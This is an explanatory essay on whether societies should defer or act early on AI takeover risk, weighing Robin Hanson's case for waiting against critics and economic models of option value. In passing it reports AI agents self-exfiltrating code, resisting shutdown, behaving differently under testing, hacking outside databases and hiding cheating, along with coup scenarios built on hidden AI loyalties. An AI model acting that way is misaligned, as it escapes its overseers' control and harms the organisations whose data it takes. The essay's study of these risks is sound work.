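# Should societies defer action on AI takeover risk, or act early on it?

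## What it means to defer or to act early

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over a society, or most of its resources, against the will of the people those systems should serve. No such event has occurred, and experts disagree about whether one ever could. Advocates of early action want research, institutions, rules or slower development to begin before anyone has shown that a takeover attempt is feasible. Advocates of deferral, the best known of whom is the American economist Robin Hanson, would leave most of that work until people can study the systems that might cause the trouble. The two sides may agree about how bad a takeover would be, and even how likely it is, because someone who thinks the danger is high may still prefer to wait if little useful work is possible today.

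### Takeover, loss of control, misuse and coups

Takeover is the extreme case of a loss of control, which happens whenever an AI system stops obeying its owners or operators. Some cases are trivial, such as a customer-service agent that goes on issuing refunds after its operator has told it to stop, but that a technician can switch off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts such events by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It plots twelve scenarios from the literature on these two axes and derives three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as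 an event can be, with human extinction as the example. A takeover lies towards the strict end but need not reach it, since people might live on for generations under systems they could not remove.

Official texts define loss of control differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues point out that the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. They also quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that wording covers faults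 that users of current systems already encounter. A society that waited for the first loss of control before acting would therefore have to act now under the bill's definition, but under the report's definition it would act only once regaining control was extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people who discuss loss of control usually have a takeover by capable AI systems in mind, and often do not define control.

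People might also give control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to cover both AI systems that actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them and societies that passively cede decisions to machines. Willing delegation is not a takeover unless people later want their authority back and the systems prevent them from regaining it.

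Misuse of AI is different from AI takeover. When a criminal has an AI system write a fraudulent message or break into a network, the problem is the user, because the system is doing what the user wants. A coup by people who use AI is also misuse, however large its effects, because humans hold power at the end of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a small group or even one person might seize a state in this way. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, or the head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys.

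The two dangers can overlap, however. Forethought considers plotters who rely on systems that only appear to be loyal; their coup might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power themselves. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. The label in these mixed cases depends on who ends up in charge, not on who started it.

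### Why anyone expects a takeover attempt

Companies are trying to build AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Training may leave such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin always lay in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to seek them whatever its final aim, even without any malice toward people. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call this the instrumental convergence thesis in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose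 AI*.

This is an argument about tendencies, and the experiments behind it are still weak. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the findings pointed towards the danger, but they came from artificial settings that may not resemble real use. Misalignment also doesn't make a takeover certain. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would have to coincide: the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Good safeguards might keep a misaligned system in check. Hanson objects on different grounds, arguing that an AI that broke away would face the same rivals and remedies that already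 restrain disloyal managers and generals.

### Four kinds of action

"Acting on AI takeover risk" can mean at least four things. The first is technical safety research on how to give systems the intended aims, detect when training has failed to do so, and contain systems that nobody can trust. The second is building expertise and institutions by training specialists, staffing government testing bodies and setting up channels for reporting incidents. The third is adopting binding rules that place enforceable duties on the companies that develop AI. The fourth is slowing development by delaying the training or release of more capable systems, whether companies agree to it or governments compel them.

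Some people want one of these now and another later. Hanson, for example, would start a little research and defer the institutions around it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that the right number of people thinking about the problem is "not zero at any time", and that a hundred, or even ten, might be enough for abstract work on what could go wrong. But he rejected "field building", the deliberate growth of a research community ahead of need, because he thought the need was too distant.

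Governments can likewise build institutions before they write rules. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to invest steadily in the capacity to evaluate AI systems, but not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. A government that took this advice could open a testing institute at once and wait to pass a licensing law until the tests could support one.

Forethought recommends that governments act early to make developers guard against coups, through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. It says preparation should begin today, since the safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems could meaningfully assist plotters. Its summary does not recommend a general slowdown. Someone who believes that nobody yet knows what good rules would contain might take the reverse position, asking companies to hold back the next generation of systems now and deferring the detailed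 rules until researchers have used the extra time to work them out.

These positions are coherent because the four actions have different downsides. Unneeded research wastes money and skilled people's time. A bad rule can outlast the mistake that produced it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that early action may entrench measures that do not work. A slowdown does more harm still if the danger proves imaginary, because it also delays any benefits the systems would have brought to medicine, science or education. Evidence that is ample to justify funding a laboratory may therefore be far too weak to justify halting an industry, and a good argument for delaying one of the four actions may not apply to the others.

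### Deferral and neglect

To defer an action is to put it off until a later date, or until specified evidence appears, while keeping the resources to take it. A legislature defers to a date when it resolves to revisit the question in three years and sets aside staff to do so. This suits cases where the missing knowledge will arrive roughly on schedule. A government could instead defer until evidence appears, by committing to impose strict security rules once a test shows that an AI system can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. Somebody then has to run the test, and the result has to come early enough for the rules to help.

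Hanson's proposal is mostly of the latter sort. He told AI Impacts that some people must always know the subject well enough to ask whether it is time to act, and that it might already be time to set up a tracking system to help tell when it is. He suggested tracking, among other things, how far automation has advanced in some 800 categories of American jobs. He conceded that such data would track the ordinary economic effects of AI and not its extreme possibilities, so it remains unclear what a tracker for takeover risk should measure.

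Neglect means that nobody has set money aside, nobody is watching the risk, and nobody has said what would change their mind. It can look like deferral for years, because little happens in either case. The difference affects one of the main economic arguments for delay. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, observes that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. This is sound if someone invests the money for that purpose, but the essay names no fund or body that would hold it. Hanson might answer that economic growth makes a society richer whether or not anyone earmarks the proceeds, but growth alone does not produce the trained people or the decision to spend.

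Some measures combine early action with deferral. For example, a legislature can pass a rule this year that burdens companies only if an AI system reaches a stated capability.

### From a blog debate to government policy

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good all raised the possibility of machines beyond human control in the early decades of computing. The present argument about timing goes back to late 2008, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, their collected edition of the debate, presents its subject as whether generally intelligent AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. "Foom" became the name for the scenario in which one system improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. According to Dai and Crowley's online reference entry,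 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two men debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the theme in 2014.

That debate was about speed, but it had implications for when to act, which Hanson explained in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. If a single system will appear all at once, at an unpredictable date, and nobody can influence it afterward, then people can affect the outcome only beforehand, and since they don't know how long they have, they should start immediately. Hanson accepted this reasoning but doubted the scenario. He added that many people had since moved away from foom without, as far as he could see, giving another reason for early work. At the time, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

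His June 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, put the same challenge to the whole field. He estimated that AI was then less than 5% of the economy, and the leading systems seemed to him close to one another in ability and improving gradually. He asked why early efforts to control AI were especially valuable if progress was not going to come in unusually large jumps. He complained that AI takeover had absorbed so much of the attention people give to the long-term future, though he did not object to small groups exploring unlikely scenarios on small budgets.

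Governments had meanwhile begun to take up the subject. Those that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Stix and colleagues describe two measures that were in place by late 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report, and the European code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control.

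The choice between acting and waiting is a central theme of the February 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues, who call it the "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may lock in the wrong measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report takes no position on particular policies, but says that managing a potential loss of control could require substantial advance preparation. Uuk and colleagues go further, arguing that weak evidence does not justify inaction when the harm could be irreversible and better research could still improve the evidence.

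### AI systems in late 2026

Reviews of what AI systems can do lag behind the systems themselves. Uuk and colleagues, writing in October 2026, assessed evidence on models available up to mid-2025 and describe those models as already one generation behind the frontier. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code to new servers. They also judged that systems could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control, but they based that judgement on an older generation, so it may not hold for the current one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, cites evidence that today's systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and it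 lists resistance to shutdown and autonomous replication among the precursors that researchers should track. Bengio and colleagues found that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, but Uuk and colleagues rated such self-awareness "weakly implausible", partly because existing tests cannot distinguish a model's knowledge of its own situation from memorised text. If Bengio and colleagues are right, a system could behave well in tests and differently in use, which would make it less safe to wait for test results before acting.

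## The argument for waiting

Hanson favours delay, although he told AI Impacts in 2019 that AI would make up a large part of the world when it arrived and would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point. He argued that people will know more later, and that resources used now will not be available then. For most problems, he said, it is better to wait until they appear "in a substantial form", and anyone who wants to start sooner has to explain why AI is an exception.

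### Premises and conclusion

Hanson makes his argument informally across several essays and interviews, most fully in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. His reasoning rests on five premises.

1. AI will improve and spread much as earlier broad technologies, such as energy and transport, did.
2. People and AI systems will help and harm each other mainly through familiar roles, such as employer and employee or customer and supplier, and competition will limit the harm.
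3. Losing control of an AI resembles a coup, in which managers or officers stop answering to the owners or government above them, and societies already cope with that danger.
4. People learn to control a system from the details of concrete versions of it.
5. Money that people invest now will pay for more analysis later.

Hanson concludes that it is not worth putting much effort into planning how to control AI systems "far in advance of seeing much detail about how AIs actually do concrete tasks" in which a loss of control would matter. His position allows for some early work, and for larger efforts once people have seen in detail how AI systems do such tasks. He does not require a disaster, or proof that a takeover is possible, before those larger efforts begin.

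He also allows two exceptions. The first is the small budget for unlikely scenarios. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said effort should be roughly in proportion to a scenario's odds, with somewhat more for scenarios with extreme consequences, though he warned that nobody can judge how extreme a scenario is before exploring it. The second is "an especially early leverage", meaning a moment after which effort could no longer change the outcome, as in foom.

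The premises about technology, competition and coups imply that a society could survive being unprepared, while the premises about learning and saving imply that it would prepare better by waiting. Hanson's argument needs both conclusions, because if the first serious failure could be fatal, a better understanding ten years later could come too late. Even if failures were survivable, there would be no reason to wait unless people learned something by waiting.

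### Competing systems and familiar roles

In the future that Hanson treats as the default, many suppliers sell AI systems at similar prices. The systems' abilities rise gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use, and each system is about as specialised as a human worker now. Rich and flexible organisations adopt them first. People deal with most problems as they appear.

Economic forecasts fit this picture fairly well. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the expectations of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the American economy to grow only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%. But growth figures measure how quickly firms adopt AI. A system could become hard to control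 inside the company that built it while national output barely changed, so slow economic change supports Hanson's premise about diffusion but provides little evidence about takeover.

Hanson's argument about roles starts from the ways people already hurt one another. An employer can exploit a worker, but the worker can leave for another employer. One army can threaten a country, but other armies can oppose it. He expects the same checks to hold when AI systems fill these roles, because each system will have AI rivals and people will have AI advisers. He points out that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people do not seem much worse off for having lived among them for centuries.

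*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a March 2023 reply by a writer who shares Yudkowsky's fears, accepts that large organisations are superintelligent in a limited sense. It argues that future AI systems will exceed them by so much that our success in managing organisations is very little evidence that we can manage AI. That depends on how far ahead one system gets and whether others keep pace. Competition may also fail to protect people even if no system pulls far ahead. Competition between employers protects workers because employers want different things and need staff. If developers train rival AI systems by similar methods that share a flaw, the rivals may be misaligned in similar ways, and a customer gains little by switching suppliers. Hanson calls it implausible that all advanced systems would merge into one to escape competition, but rival systems could share a flaw without merging.

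### The taxi firm

Hanson's best-known example is a taxi firm that uses an AI for scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. He also considers harder cases, in which an AI that runs the whole firm ignores its investors, or an AI that commands an army ignores its government. The investors or the government might cut off outside supplies, though he concedes that the AI could do substantial damage before it ran out of resources. He accepts this risk because owners already cope with coups and one firm's loss of control seldom threatens its neighbours. Where bystanders are at risk, as with cars and planes, he relies on liability and insurance.

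The scheduling fault is easy to notice because service gets worse and passengers complain. The example tells us less about a scheduler that dispatches cars well while doing something its owners would forbid, such as copying customer records to an outside server. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one commenter insisted that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate if many customers began to leave. Another answered that a misaligned superintelligence would be unlikely to let revenue fall before its takeover had succeeded. This answer assumes a system with far more foresight than scheduling requires, but it does show that a firm's ordinary accounts would miss misbehavior that doesn't reduce revenue.

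### The year 1000

Hanson argued in an interview with AI Impacts that early preparation is futile, comparing it to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with modern problems such as nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. They could not have built a useful field of study because they knew nothing of the weapons, networks or police forces involved. He said advocates of field building must therefore show that the time it takes roughly matches the time left, and he called the effort "crazy" if they are off by a factor of ten.

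In 2023 Hanson moved the date to 1500 and made the same point about twentieth-century organisations and weapons. In the passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he recommended either saving resources for later or finding better ways to control today's organisations. One of his suggestions was decision markets, in which people bet on the consequences of a choice before anyone makes it.

The reply grants that control is complicated and present knowledge is inadequate, and that the comparison with 1500 is fair in this respect. It rejects the comparison on three other grounds: the thing to be controlled would be much more intelligent than any team of people, a failure would probably mean extinction, and all of this is likely to happen within a decade or two. The short timeline weakens the analogy most, because Hanson's own test for building a field is about time. People in 1500 had four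 centuries. If AI researchers have twenty years, they are more like engineers in 1920 thinking about the aircraft of 1940, who could examine existing flying machines and foresee some of the problems. The claim about extinction also weakens the analogy, because people after 1500 learned to manage new weapons and organisations partly by surviving their mistakes.

Hanson also worried that if many people warned the public long before the problem became acute, the public would learn to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering and would not listen when the problem became urgent. This is a fair objection to a publicity campaign, but a weak one to research that most of the public never hears about.

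### What people can learn without the finished system

A good deal of evidence supports the premise that people learn control from concrete systems. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation the tool had been relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also mention an early Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected such long ones. Nobody needed a deep theory to prevent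 either failure, but people discovered both only after the systems were in real use.

Foresight has sometimes worked too. One comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident during the Manhattan Project by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. Feynman had real laboratories to inspect and a quantitative theory of chain reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how training gives an AI system its aims. The example therefore supports Hanson on the value of detail, but it also shows that people can learn enough from early versions of a dangerous technology to prevent its first disaster.

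AI researchers have early versions to work with. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a response to the 2019 conversation, claims that there are already dozens of specific open safety problems that people can make real progress on. Nobody can yet know how many of the solutions would carry over to much more capable systems, and some surely won't. But this uncertainty also affects Hanson's plan to wait for better detail. If lessons from today's systems transfer to those of 2035, some of the work can start now. If they don't, lessons from the systems of 2034 may not either, and waiting would never produce knowledge in time.

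### Has Hanson's condition been met?

In 2022 Hanson wrote that no recent machine-learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". By 2026 there was more evidence to consider. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes the publicity over an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's rival Anthropic then checked its own systems and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Fowler compares the break-ins to a virus escaping from a laboratory and concludes that developers' controls are insufficient.

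Even people who dislike talk of AI catastrophe accept the main facts of the Hugging Face case. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmentalism, says that the agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That doubt bears on what the agents wanted, or whether they wanted anything, but it matters less to Hanson's condition, which concerns what systems do when losing control of them would be harmful.

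The agents did not take lasting control of anything. *So where's this AI thing going*, a 2026 post by an AI safety researcher, says the agents involved in incidents in May and June did little damage and failed to hide the evidence, though the researcher expects much worse from more competent systems. Hanson's 2022 remark may still be true, since nobody has shown that any of these agents was trying to seize power.

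Hanson's condition for starting work is weaker than that. It requires detail about AI systems performing concrete tasks in which loss of control matters. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test of its abilities provides such detail, because researchers can study which instructions it ignored, which barriers failed and how long it took anyone to notice. Hanson could object that the systems still differ from the ones people fear. In 2023 he said that chatbots were especially unlike a broadly capable agent that improves itself and hides its intentions. The agents of 2026 are closer to that description, because they pursue objectives through many steps and have concealed some of what they did. On a plain reading, his condition for serious technical work on control has been met.

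Building a field depends on Hanson's other test, whether the time it takes matches the time that remains. Hanson distrusted the 40 or 50 years that AI researchers usually gave for human-level AI. He noted that when a survey instead asked them when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates about twice as distant. He put more trust in what researchers said about progress in their own specialities over the previous 20 years, and he based his estimate of at least a century on that. He also told AI Impacts that past experience would stop being relevant if the regime changed, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field.

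Many people now think that it has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on Google DeepMind's website, calls human-level AI "a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organisations". That is a goal rather than a forecast, and companies raising money have reasons to sound confident. *So where's this AI thing going* puts educated guesses at two years to a few decades. Opinion also changes quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the mood reversed just as he finished researching a piece on why expectations were lengthening. He still lists four reasons why the wait could be long. Training a researcher takes about five years and establishing an institution takes longer, so the match Hanson asked for exists across most of the range from two years to a few decades, but not if his estimate of a century was right.

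### Hanson in 2026

Hanson has not said that the time to start has come. He returned to the subject in 2026, addressing people who want to pause AI development, and gave no new date for human-level AI. He described AI systems as humanity's descendants, made in its image from human texts and inheriting human values, including some respect for ancestors. He said people should expect these descendants to differ from them, disagree with them and win conflicts with them. He granted that the descendants might kill their ancestors but saw little reason to expect it, and he was willing to use liability as a modest deterrent to the worst scenarios.

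He had made a similar argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he called on people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. He had also told interviewers in 2019 that every generation has lost control of the next one and watched its values change.

The argument for waiting was that people knew too little to prepare well, and more knowledge could answer it. The newer argument is that being overtaken by AI systems need not be a disaster. Evidence about those systems' abilities cannot answer it, because it depends on what people should value in their successors. It gives someone who wants humans to stay in charge no reason to postpone safety work. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks. Human children have an evolved capacity for attachment and depend on their parents for years, whereas a system trained on human writing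 has learned from accounts of betrayal and conquest as well as family loyalty.

Hanson also had practical objections to a pause. He believes that societies which blocked big changes have mostly fared badly, that a committee with authority to wait until AI seemed safe would keep blocking it, and that a worldwide pause would require frightening powers. He added that people learn about AI mostly from experience, so they would learn little while development stood still. This follows from his premise about concrete systems if the systems do not exist yet, but it is much less convincing for systems already running, which researchers could keep testing while developers held back the next generation. All of these are objections to slowing development, and they do not weaken the case for research and testing institutes.

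### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a position close to Hanson's for different reasons. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean minor. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric power. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

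Those figures predate the current generation of agents. Much higher ones might not undermine the essay's argument, which the essay says would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. It argues that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that deployment is slow where mistakes could do serious harm. The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this part of the argument because they took place in developers' own tests, and slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not contain an agent that escapes from a test.

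Hanson would save the money and analyse the problem when it is clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would be a mistake, and say such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it.

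They also give regulation more credit for the slow pace on which both arguments rely. High-stakes uses of AI spread slowly partly because bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration already supervise medical devices, and the essay says that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. Its example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Acting after the event was good enough because prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. A society can deal with problems as they appear, as Hanson imagines, only if it can recover from the harms as quickly and the institutions to handle them already exist.

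The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents its account as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. A reader could accept it as the most likely future and still think a takeover is probable enough to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience allows for this, since a society can strengthen its defences without first deciding which forecast is right.

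## When waiting pays and when it does not

Since the 1970s, economists have studied choices where one option is hard to undo and more information will come later. Their work supports Hanson's general preference for waiting, but only under conditions that AI may not meet.

### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. A government that allows building this year cannot get the wilderness back. If it refuses, it can still allow building next year, when it may know more about what the wilderness is worth. Preservation is therefore worth more than the benefits the land yields this year, and economists call the extra amount option value. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who treat the average outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even for planners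 who are neutral about risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The firm loses a year's sales by waiting but avoids the risk of owning a factory that never repays its cost.

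Waiting is the better choice here because the firm is certain to learn the price within a year and can still build afterwards. If a rival might take the only suitable site in the meantime, the firm could do better by building at once, before it knows the price.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

A takeover is lasting by definition, so people who want early action can compare continued AI development to building on the wilderness, which can't be undone. People who want to defer rules can reply that regulation is also hard to reverse. A licensing law gives jobs to the officials who administer it and protects established firms from new competitors, so legislators may struggle to repeal it. Hanson wrote in 2023 that regulation inspired by vague fears had mostly stopped many promising technologies rather than only slowing them. Delaying AI could also cause irreversible harm if people die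 of diseases that the delayed systems would have cured.

Option value therefore favours actions that are easy to reverse and that keep other actions available, but it doesn't settle the dispute on its own. *Radical Optionality* applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that governments should build the capacity to govern it now, whether they are optimists or pessimists. A government can close a testing institute that proves unnecessary, but staffing a new one takes time. Option value is a weaker argument for a binding rule or a long halt, because these are harder to undo.

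### A two-period model

A small model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that the danger of a takeover is real with probability p, and that a takeover would cost L. A society can act now at a cost of c, which removes the danger. Or it can wait. If the danger is real, convincing evidence then appears in time with probability q, and the society acts late at a cost of c′. If the danger is real and no timely evidence appears, the society loses L. If there was never any danger, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is

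p[qc′ + (1 − q)L]

and the cost of acting now is simply c.

Suppose p = 5%, L = 1,000, c = 10 and c′ = 20. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. If q is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 5.9, so waiting is better. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is 15.7, so acting now is better. The two choices break even when q is about 0.82.

Most of the cost of waiting comes from cases where no warning arrives. At q = 0.9, those cases account for 5 of the 5.9, and late action accounts for the other 0.9. Even if acting late cost 100, ten times as much as acting early, waiting would cost 9.5, still slightly less than acting early. The higher cost of a late remedy is therefore a weak objection to waiting on its own. The objection is much stronger if delay leaves no time for any remedy.

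The break-even value of q is (L − c/p)/(L − c′). Below it, acting now is better. It rises quickly with the probability and size of the danger:

| Probability that the danger is real (p) | Break-even q if L = 1,000 | Break-even q if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Someone who puts p at 1% and L at 1,000 has no reason to act early, however poor the warning. If the same person puts p at 10%, they should wait only if a timely warning is very likely. Two people can agree about p but disagree about when to act because only one of them expects a timely warning.

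### Weak remedies and false alarms

In the model, early action always works. Suppose instead that it removes a real danger in only a share of cases, and otherwise leaves the society as if it had waited. Acting now is then worthwhile only if that share, multiplied by the loss from waiting, exceeds c. At q = 0.7, early action must succeed in at least 64% of cases. If it succeeds in half, the break-even q falls from 0.82 to 0.61. This supports the position of Hanson, who doubts that people can do much about systems they have not seen.

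Early work may be worth funding even if it prevents nothing directly. Each percentage point that better tests add to q lowers the cost of waiting by 0.49, so a testing programme that raised q from 0.7 to 0.9 would save 9.8, almost the cost of complete protection in the original example. Even someone who planned to defer all other action would have reason to fund such a programme.

Warnings can also be wrong. If an alarm sounds with probability f when there is no danger, and the society responds by spending c′, false alarms add (1 − p)fc′ to the cost of waiting. When q is 0.9 and f is 10%, that cost rises from 5.9 to 7.8. Waiting loses its advantage when f reaches about 22%. Making the alarm more sensitive usually raises both q and f. With these numbers, a society should accept up to 2.5 extra percentage points of false alarms for one extra point of true warning, as long as people do not start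 ignoring real alarms because of the false ones.

The cost of early action depends on whether people can reverse it. Suppose c is the cost of a rule, at 2 a year for five years, and researchers learn after two years whether the danger is real. By then it may be too late to start preparing, but legislators can still repeal the rule. If they repeal it when there is no danger, it costs 4 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest, or 4.3 on average. Acting early is then better than waiting even at q = 0.9. If they can't repeal the rule and its total cost reaches 30, the break-even q drops to 0.41. Disagreement about whether governments ever repeal rules can therefore matter as much as disagreement about AI.

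### Adopting a technology while learning about it

In the two-period model, evidence arrives once or not at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns gradually. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date and harms the sectors that have switched, in proportion to the technology's productivity. Some of those sectors cannot switch back.

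A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, μληD. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. D is the present value of the damage to a sector that cannot switch back, including the lost output of the old technology. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In one numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%.

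The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors would be trapped. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage grows with its productivity, and a short delay loses only a small part of its large future gains. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with output. In either case, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm.

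These long delays depend on the model's assumption that a disaster is equally likely to arrive in a given year whether one sector has switched or all of them have, so people learn nothing extra from wider use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. If Hanson is right that people learn how to control AI from systems in use, some of the delay would be wasted. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing technologies and finds that policies that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, though the best approach depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits.

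The model also fits AI takeover only loosely. Its only bad news is the disaster itself, so the planner gets no earlier warnings. The planner controls how quickly the economy adopts the technology, but a takeover might begin inside a developer's laboratory before most of the economy had adopted it.

### Growth, survival and spending

In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much risk people should accept in return for growth, using a model in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Lashkari sets out the mathematics in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Its chance of surviving is e^(−δT), where δ is the annual risk, and its consumption grows at the rate g until it stops running the AI. Society should stop when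 the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ.

If growth is 10% and the annual risk is 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. A year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, and this figure rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how much they still gain from extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off faster, as in another standard formula, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which formula is better, so the model can support either running the AI for decades or stopping within a few years. Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would reduce deaths from other causes.

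Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extends the model so that society can pause deployment to work on safety and can grow without AI. These changes weaken the case for accepting high risks. They also make the model more realistic, because people who decline a dangerous system today do not give up all future growth.

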